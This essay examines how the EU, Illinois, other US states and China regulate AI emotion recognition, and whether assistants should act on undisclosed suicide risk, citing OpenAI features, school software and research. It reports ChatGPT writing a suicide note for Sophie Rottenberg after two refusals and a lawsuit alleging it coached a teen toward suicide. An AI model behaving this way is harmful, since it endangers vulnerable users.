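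An assistant could wait for a user's low mood before making a sales offer. Selling the user a bar of chocolate would cause no significant harm, but the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation might apply if the assistant sold a large loan to someone in a manic episode. The Act also forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but a low mood is not one of these. A timed offer that counts as manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition could therefore be lawful under the Act, though consumer and data protection law would still apply.

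### When a mood becomes health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from processing biometric data used to identify someone, or any health data, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, because it covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Software that measures a tense brow without identifying the person is therefore using biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

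The home assistant described earlier protects visitors by checking whether each voice belongs to the enrolled user. Matching voices is a form of identification, so this check comes under the stricter rule, even though an assistant that analysed every visitor's mood without identifying anyone might not. Visitors are still better off with the check, but the developer has to justify it, for instance by deleting each unmatched voice immediately.

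Health data includes information that reveals someone's mental health. A pain score or an estimated chance of depression would normally qualify, but a guess that someone is annoyed normally would not. States such as low mood and stress fall in between. The sensor may also matter, since heart or brain measurements are more likely to count as health data than a facial expression is. The Sympatheia system converts either a webcam image or a heart reading into the same two numbers, so the same estimate could receive different protection depending on which sensor was used.

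A company might try to avoid the stricter rule by calling a depression score "low energy". The rule should still apply if the score reveals something about the user's health, but users and regulators would have to find out how the company trained the software and what the score predicts.

### Therapists and chatbots in the United States

Illinois has tighter restrictions for a small group, licensed therapists. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on August 1, 2025, forbids them to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". It covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors and several other professions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Unlike the EU's definition, the ban makes no distinction between voice, face and words, and clients can't waive it.

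Consent matters only for the uses that the law permits. Before recording a session so that AI can help write the notes, a therapist must tell the client in writing that the therapist will use AI and why, and then get the client's written consent. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up doesn't count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent at any time. These conditions are close to the standard for meaningful consent in the previous section.

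The law doesn't specify what counts as detecting an emotion. A program that writes "client reported feeling hopeless" is recording a statement, but one that writes "client seemed hopeless" has arguably detected a mental state. A human assistant might use either sentence in the same notes.

Physicians aren't among the licensed professionals the law covers, so a family doctor in Illinois could run depression software on a patient's voice without breaking this law, but a psychologist could not. The law also allows a kitchen assistant to estimate its user's mood, as long as the assistant's maker doesn't offer therapy. The law's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, yet here it restricts qualified providers and not general assistants. One argument for this is that a wrong label may do more damage in therapy, where clients are trying to understand their own feelings and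 may trust whatever the therapist accepts.

Other state laws treat such data as a privacy matter. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. How much emotion software the law covers depends largely on whether the measurements could identify someone. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is broader in one respect, because it covers health information that a company infers from data that isn't about health.

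By contrast, New York and California passed laws in 2025 that require companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. Because these laws concern what a user expresses, a company could plausibly comply by analysing only the user's words, not their tone of voice.

### China's duty to respond

China came close to requiring companies to assess their users' emotions. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), which contains draft rules for human-like AI services, would have required providers to be able to recognise a user's state, to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a human would have had to take over the conversation.

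The final rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026, contain neither the explicit duty to assess emotions nor the human takeover. As their Japanese translation shows, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) instead requires providers to identify safety risks to users promptly, while protecting their privacy. What a provider must do next depends on what it finds:

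| Finding | Required response |
|---|---|
| Extreme swings in mood | Generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| A clear threat to life, such as suicide or self-harm, or a major financial loss | Intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| Signs of excessive dependence | Remind the user prominently that the content comes from AI |

The rules have changed less from the draft than it seems. Providers still need some way to notice users in extreme states, because they must identify safety risks and their safety assessments must cover how they recognise such users. These duties apply even without the finding that triggers each of the three responses, so a company can't avoid them by never looking. The rules don't specify whether providers should use words, tone or facial expressions, so a provider could choose the least intrusive method that works.

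China's rules cover only services that imitate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't offer such interaction. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone is harmed, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

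China is stricter than the EU about the timed sales offer. Providers may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their rights and interests, even if the damage isn't significant. Providers must also let parents receive safety alerts and see an overview of how their child uses the service, so a twelve-year-old who confides in a chatbot can't count on keeping it from their parents.

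### One model under conflicting rules

The bans and the duties to respond rarely apply to the same product. China exempts ordinary work assistants from its duties to respond, and work is one of the two places where the EU bans emotion recognition. But a developer whose model serves several markets may need it to notice despair in a companion app in Shanghai and ignore a despairing tone in an office in Berlin. If emotion recognition is done by a separate classifier, the developer can turn it off in the office. A model that goes straight from sound to speech would need the same check or transcript mode as for home users who refuse every permission.

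Inferring mental states only from words would avoid much of the conflict, since the EU's ban doesn't cover text and the duties in China, New York and California don't specify which signals to use. It wouldn't help a therapist in Illinois, who apparently may not run software over a client's messages to look for suicidal feelings, while a companion chatbot in New York must have a way to deal with such feelings when a user expresses them. The difference is easier to defend because the therapist is trained to notice these feelings without software, but software might catch a message that the therapist hadn't yet read.

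### A home assistant, an office assistant and a pain app

The same signal can lead to quite different duties in the three settings below.

| | Voice assistant at home | The same assistant at work | Pain app in a care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | May infer emotion from voice, with notice | May not infer workers' emotions from voice, with narrow exceptions | Outside the emotion rules, but processes health data |
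| Illinois therapy law | Applies only if the company offers therapy | Applies if therapists use it on clients | Doesn't apply to ordinary pain care |
| China's companion rules | Apply if it offers ongoing emotional interaction | Don't apply unless it offers such interaction | Don't apply unless it offers such interaction |

Suppose a home assistant infers from a flat "I'm fine" that the user is upset. In the EU, the AI Act requires notice to the people exposed to the system, including a dinner guest. A line in the account holder's settings won't reach the guest, but a spoken notice or a visible light might. The Act doesn't require the company to ask permission, but the GDPR may, particularly if the software estimates depression.

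Suppose an employer installs the same assistant, and a worker tells it that their boss will fire them unless the code gets fixed. The assistant may respond to the stress in those words, as Anthropic's constitution suggests Claude might. If it infers the same stress from a shaking voice, the ban applies, even if the worker agreed and the aim was only to be considerate. OpenAI's usage policies forbid its customers to make such inferences, in terms close to the Act's, but those policies don't prevent a model from responding to tone.

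The law is less clear when someone working from home talks to their own assistant during a break. Their kitchen may be a workplace under the Commission's broad definition. But the employer didn't supply the assistant and never sees the results, so the imbalance of power that justifies the ban is largely missing.

The care home has more freedom to use a pain app such as PainChek, because pain isn't an emotion under the AI Act. The home still needs a lawful basis for processing health data, such as explicit consent or the GDPR's exception for health care. AI in products such as medical devices can be high-risk under the Act, and the duties for those systems start on August 2, 2028. In the United States, the FDA's authorisation limits which professionals may use PainChek and for which residents.

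If the app's developer added a loneliness score based on the resident's face, that score would be emotion recognition, and the home would then have to give notice of it. The tool for surgical patients that Tarkhan and colleagues tested would already raise this problem in the EU, because it increases the pain score when a classifier labels the face angry.

PainChek has a carer tick fear and distress on a checklist. The carer may decide from a resident's face that she is distressed and add a point to her pain score. If the software were used to infer distress from her face, the EU's rules on emotion recognition would apply.

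## Should an assistant act on signs of danger the user has not disclosed?

The case for reading faces and voices is strongest when a user's life is at risk and they don't mention it, or deny it. An unnecessary question does little harm compared with a death, so even weak evidence might justify acting. But many suicidal people do tell chatbots plainly, and assistants don't always respond well even then.

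### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Months later, a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She mostly used it for things like recipes and cover letters, but she had also used a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry, and she told Harry about her suicidal thoughts. Her mother, Laura Reiley, says Sophie's human therapist did not know about them.

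The headline overstates how much Reiley's daughter hid from her parents. In an essay quoted on the blog Up@dawn 2.0 (2025), Reiley wrote that her daughter told them in December that she was suicidal, but presented the crisis as temporary and reassured them. She mainly hid how serious it was.

Rottenberg's messages to ChatGPT showed that she was in danger, without any analysis of her voice. When she said that suicidal thoughts were holding back her recovery, ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included therapy and 988, the US crisis line that people can call or text. Reiley thinks the bullet points were easy to ignore. ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note, then wrote one the third time Rottenberg asked. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, said she would first have asked what the suicidal thoughts had been like that day and what happened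 just before they began. She would also have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist.

The failure was in the response, and an estimate from her voice would have added little to what she had already typed. She seemed well enough to reassure her parents, even though she was living with them and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. An assistant trained on voices might arguably have noticed what they missed. If anything, though, her case suggests that a person in great danger can look and sound well, although one case can't show how often that happens.

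### What OpenAI does with words

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in any given week. With 900 million weekly users, that would be 1.35 million people. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can greatly affect the estimate.

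Some of the detection goes beyond explicit statements. Asking how to find a new home for a dog is ordinary, but it may signal danger if the user wrote last week that their family would be better off without them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier remarks of this kind. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT consults them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. On deliberately difficult tests about suicide and self-harm that spanned several conversations, the update improved ChatGPT's rate of safe responses by 39%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes.

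This is still inference, because the user with the dog never mentioned suicide. But unlike a slight change in pitch, a message contains words the user chose, and a human reviewer can read it and disagree with the software.

When an assistant acts on signs of danger, most users get a more careful reply and a referral to a crisis line. That may not be enough. OpenAI said in a court filing that ChatGPT had told Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, more than 100 times to seek help (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). His family's lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of coaching him toward suicide.

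OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that since May 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to contact a person the user has chosen. An adult user names one person, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start talking to them. Trained reviewers then read the conversation, ideally within an hour. If they see a serious risk, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, without a transcript. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that no conversation will go to these reviewers unless ChatGPT has told the user. This is close to the "Tell" permission in the consent flow described earlier, except that the user doesn't approve each message.

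The feature helps only people who find it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a new user set up a ChatGPT account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app. In September the feature also didn't work in ChatGPT's voice mode, although OpenAI said it was working on that. Human review may be another bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages.

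Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also get alerts, but these seem unreliable. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. ChatGPT also missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made. OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). If the findings are even roughly right, OpenAI could help more teenagers by responding properly to what they type than by analysing how they sound.

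### Whether a voice or face reveals suicide risk

Responding better to what users say won't help those who never mention suicidal thoughts. In 2019, Catherine McHugh and colleagues pooled studies of whether people who died by suicide had earlier expressed suicidal thoughts, and estimated that only 41% had. Some of the others may not have been suicidal when a clinician asked, since the studies often followed people for years. But some were probably hiding it, and their cases are the best argument for looking at signs other than words.

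The best-known attempt to find such signs in speech is a 2017 study by John Pestian of Cincinnati Children's Hospital and colleagues. They interviewed 379 people who were suicidal, mentally ill but not suicidal, or neither. Software that combined people's words with the sound of their voices put them in the right group up to 85% of the time.

That is far better than guessing, but clinicians had already identified the suicidal patients in the study. The results therefore can't show that software would recognise someone who was concealing suicidal thoughts, which is the only case where an assistant would need to infer them. The interviewers also asked about hope, secrets and emotional pain, and an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe, gives software much less evidence.

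There is less evidence on faces. In 2000, Marc Archinard and colleagues in Geneva reported on filmed interviews between a psychiatrist and 59 patients who had recently attempted suicide. Ten of them tried again within two years. The psychiatrist's facial expressions distinguished these patients better than her written predictions did, partly because she had frowned more while talking to them. Perhaps she had picked up something she couldn't put into words. But ten patients and one psychiatrist are too few to build a tool on, and the clue was in the face of an experienced clinician, which an assistant's camera won't capture.

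Predicting who will die by suicide is harder still, even with medical records. Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 prediction models in 2019. Most had good overall accuracy, but in most, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. An assistant would also be trying to detect something rare. If 0.15% of users were hiding suicidal plans, and a test had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only one in 75 of the users it flagged would have such plans.

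### An app in more than 80 schools

Schools have already used software of this kind on children. Clarigent Health, a start-up in the portfolio of Cincinnati Children's, sold an app called Clairity that transcribed and analysed counselling sessions. More than 80 schools around Cincinnati used it to assess pupils' suicide risk. The company also promised the public that it could "measure your mental health in five minutes", and charged $180 for an assessment.

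Reporters at the Cincinnati Enquirer obtained records from 65 school districts and interviewed clinicians who knew Clarigent's app. None of the schools that used it had data showing that it had helped prevent suicide, according to the newspaper's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* (2025). A 2023 study found that the app could identify signs of poor mental health, but Clarigent paid for the study, and its employees and consultants helped write it. The reporters found no independent evidence. The local juvenile court dropped the app after two years because of technical problems. Clarigent also trained its AI on the language of a mostly white population, so some researchers doubted its accuracy for other young people.

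The lack of data on prevention counts against the app less than it seems to. If the 80 schools had 500 pupils each, and 5 in every 100,000 pupils died by suicide each year, the expected number of deaths across all of them would be about two a year. No school could tell from its own records whether the app had changed that. But Clarigent could have run easier tests, such as whether independent clinicians agreed with the app about which pupils were at risk, and whether the app found any who had been missed by the counsellor, who was already in the room and could ask.

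Clarigent vacated its office and took down its website about two months after the investigation. As with Kintsugi, the closure doesn't show that the technology failed. But the schools had used it on children for years without knowing whether it worked.

### Offering support before the user asks

Clairity analysed conversations that a counsellor had already arranged, but researchers at the University of Ottawa want to reach people who haven't sought help. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes their system, UbiMyTherapist, which collects heart rate variability (small changes in the time between heartbeats), tone of speech and written text from everyday devices such as a smartwatch and earbuds. The system combines these data in a "digital twin", a computer model of the individual user, and offers support when it estimates that the user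 is distressed.

A personal model is a sensible way to handle naturally flat voices, because it could compare each user with their own usual behavior. Combining signals could also help, though they can all be misleading at once. For example, someone who has just run for a bus has a racing heart and a strained voice.

The researchers evaluated the system with 24 people, which is enough to learn whether people find such a system usable or pleasant, but not whether it would recognise a suicidal crisis. At OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15%, a group of 24 followed for a year would include about two weeks in which someone showed suicidal intent. A larger trial should compare the system with one that offers support at random times. If users benefited equally from both, the benefit would come from the offer itself, and the heart monitor would be unnecessary.

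### When the danger is medical

Inference is easier to defend in some medical emergencies. In 2019, Justin Chan and colleagues at the University of Washington described software that lets a smart speaker or phone recognise agonal breathing, the gasping that often accompanies cardiac arrest. They trained it on recordings of emergency calls, and it detected the gasps with a sensitivity of about 97% and a specificity above 99%. The person gasping can't ask for help or give consent, and almost anyone would want the assistant to call an ambulance. Agonal breathing also has a distinctive sound, and researchers have found no comparable sound that identifies suicidal people.

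A stroke is a harder case because the person may still be talking. Suppose one side of a user's face has dropped and his speech is slurred, but he says "I'm fine." Some people who have had a stroke don't realise anything is wrong. He has first-person authority over how he feels, but not over whether blood is reaching his brain, so the assistant can doubt him without violating that authority. It should still speak to him first. It could ask him to smile and raise both arms, as first-aiders do to check for a stroke, and he might reply that he has had facial palsy for years. If he can't make these movements or doesn't answer, the assistant should call for help.

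Suicidal intent is different because it is itself a mental state, and one that the person may be hiding deliberately.

### Whether a clinician's duty transfers

Therapists sometimes have a legal duty to break a confidence. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenson*, a California appeal court declined to extend this duty to warning a suicidal patient's parents. Therapists must still treat suicidal patients with professional care, which may include arranging emergency admission, but the rules vary from place to place.

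OpenAI makes a similar distinction. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company said it might report imminent threats against others to the police, but was not reporting self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Fox News reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described calling the authorities as "very reasonable" when a young person talks seriously about suicide and the company can't reach the parents.

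There is a good case that an assistant takes on some of a therapist's duty to act once a user has disclosed a danger. Rottenberg's chatbot called itself her therapist and received confidences that a therapist would have acted on. A company can't reasonably accept that role and treat the confidences as ordinary text. But a clinician can assess a patient in person and arrange care, while an assistant may not know a user's real name or location. Its duty should match what it can do well, such as asking about the danger, staying on the subject and connecting the user with a trained person. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR she would like a trained human to join such conversations. New York and California already require companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

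An assistant's duty to respond when a user discloses danger doesn't imply a duty to search for signs of undisclosed danger. A therapist who hears a threat has to act on it, but doesn't have to search patients' bags in case they are hiding something.

Supporters of stronger intervention can point out that suicidal crises often pass. A 2002 review by David Owens and colleagues suggests that more than nine in ten people who survive an attempt don't later die by suicide. Many might therefore be glad afterwards that someone overrode their wishes, which makes paternalism easier to defend here than in the case of an angry email.

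Intervention can also do harm, and a false alarm exposes the user to that risk without any benefit. A relative whom the assistant alerts may be the cause of the distress. Police may arrive armed and without mental health training. About a fifth of the people in The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the US had shown signs of mental illness.

People may also disclose less if they expect an alert. In a 2020 study by Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber of 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists, 70 percent said they feared practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes users' anger when they learned that the company might report threats against others to the police. Their anger doesn't prove that anyone confided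 less, and OpenAI hasn't published figures that would settle it. Alerts based on voice could suppress more disclosure than alerts based on words, because users can leave out a sentence but can withhold their voice only by not speaking to the assistant at all.

Getting the user's agreement in advance avoids much of this conflict. Whiteside and her colleagues ran focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, and participants wanted to choose a trusted contact while they were thinking clearly. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who have never opened up about such thoughts may be more reluctant to sign up, partly because suicidal people often believe they are a burden. An opt-in system will therefore tend to miss the people who most need someone to notice. That is a real drawback, but a voice test that is wrong 74 times out of 75 would be a poor way to reach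 them.

### Asking about suicide

Asking people about suicide does not seem to put the idea in their heads, though many people worry that it could. In a randomised trial published in 2005, Madelyn Gould and colleagues gave 2,342 high school students in New York State a survey, which included questions about suicide for half of them. Two days later, those students were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. Among students with symptoms of depression, those who had been asked about suicide were, if anything, less distressed. In 2014, Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of adolescents and adults, and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked about suicide.

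These studies used questionnaires and interviews, which people expect to contain personal questions. A kitchen speaker that asked about suicide in front of children might do harm that no trial has measured, and a user who heard the question every week might start giving automatic answers. An assistant should therefore ask in private and begin with an open question, such as "How have you been lately?" If the answer suggests hopelessness, it should ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, because a vague question makes it easy to give a vague reply.

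Asking gives users a chance to explain, correct a mistake or refuse, which silent inference does not. McHugh's figures suggest that asking will still miss people who deny being suicidal. But an assistant couldn't justify calling the user's sister or the police over a flag that is right one time in 75, so the most it could do is ask. Reading the voice might help it choose whom to ask and when. To test this, researchers could randomly assign consenting users to an assistant that asks after changes in their voice or to one that asks only after they say something worrying, such as that they haven't slept for weeks. They could then count how many people in each group disclosed a danger and accepted help.

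If a user answers "no", the assistant should accept the answer without treating it as proof of safety. It can mention that help is available and that the user can raise the subject at any time. If the user later types or says that they want to die, the assistant should act on those words, whatever their voice sounds like.
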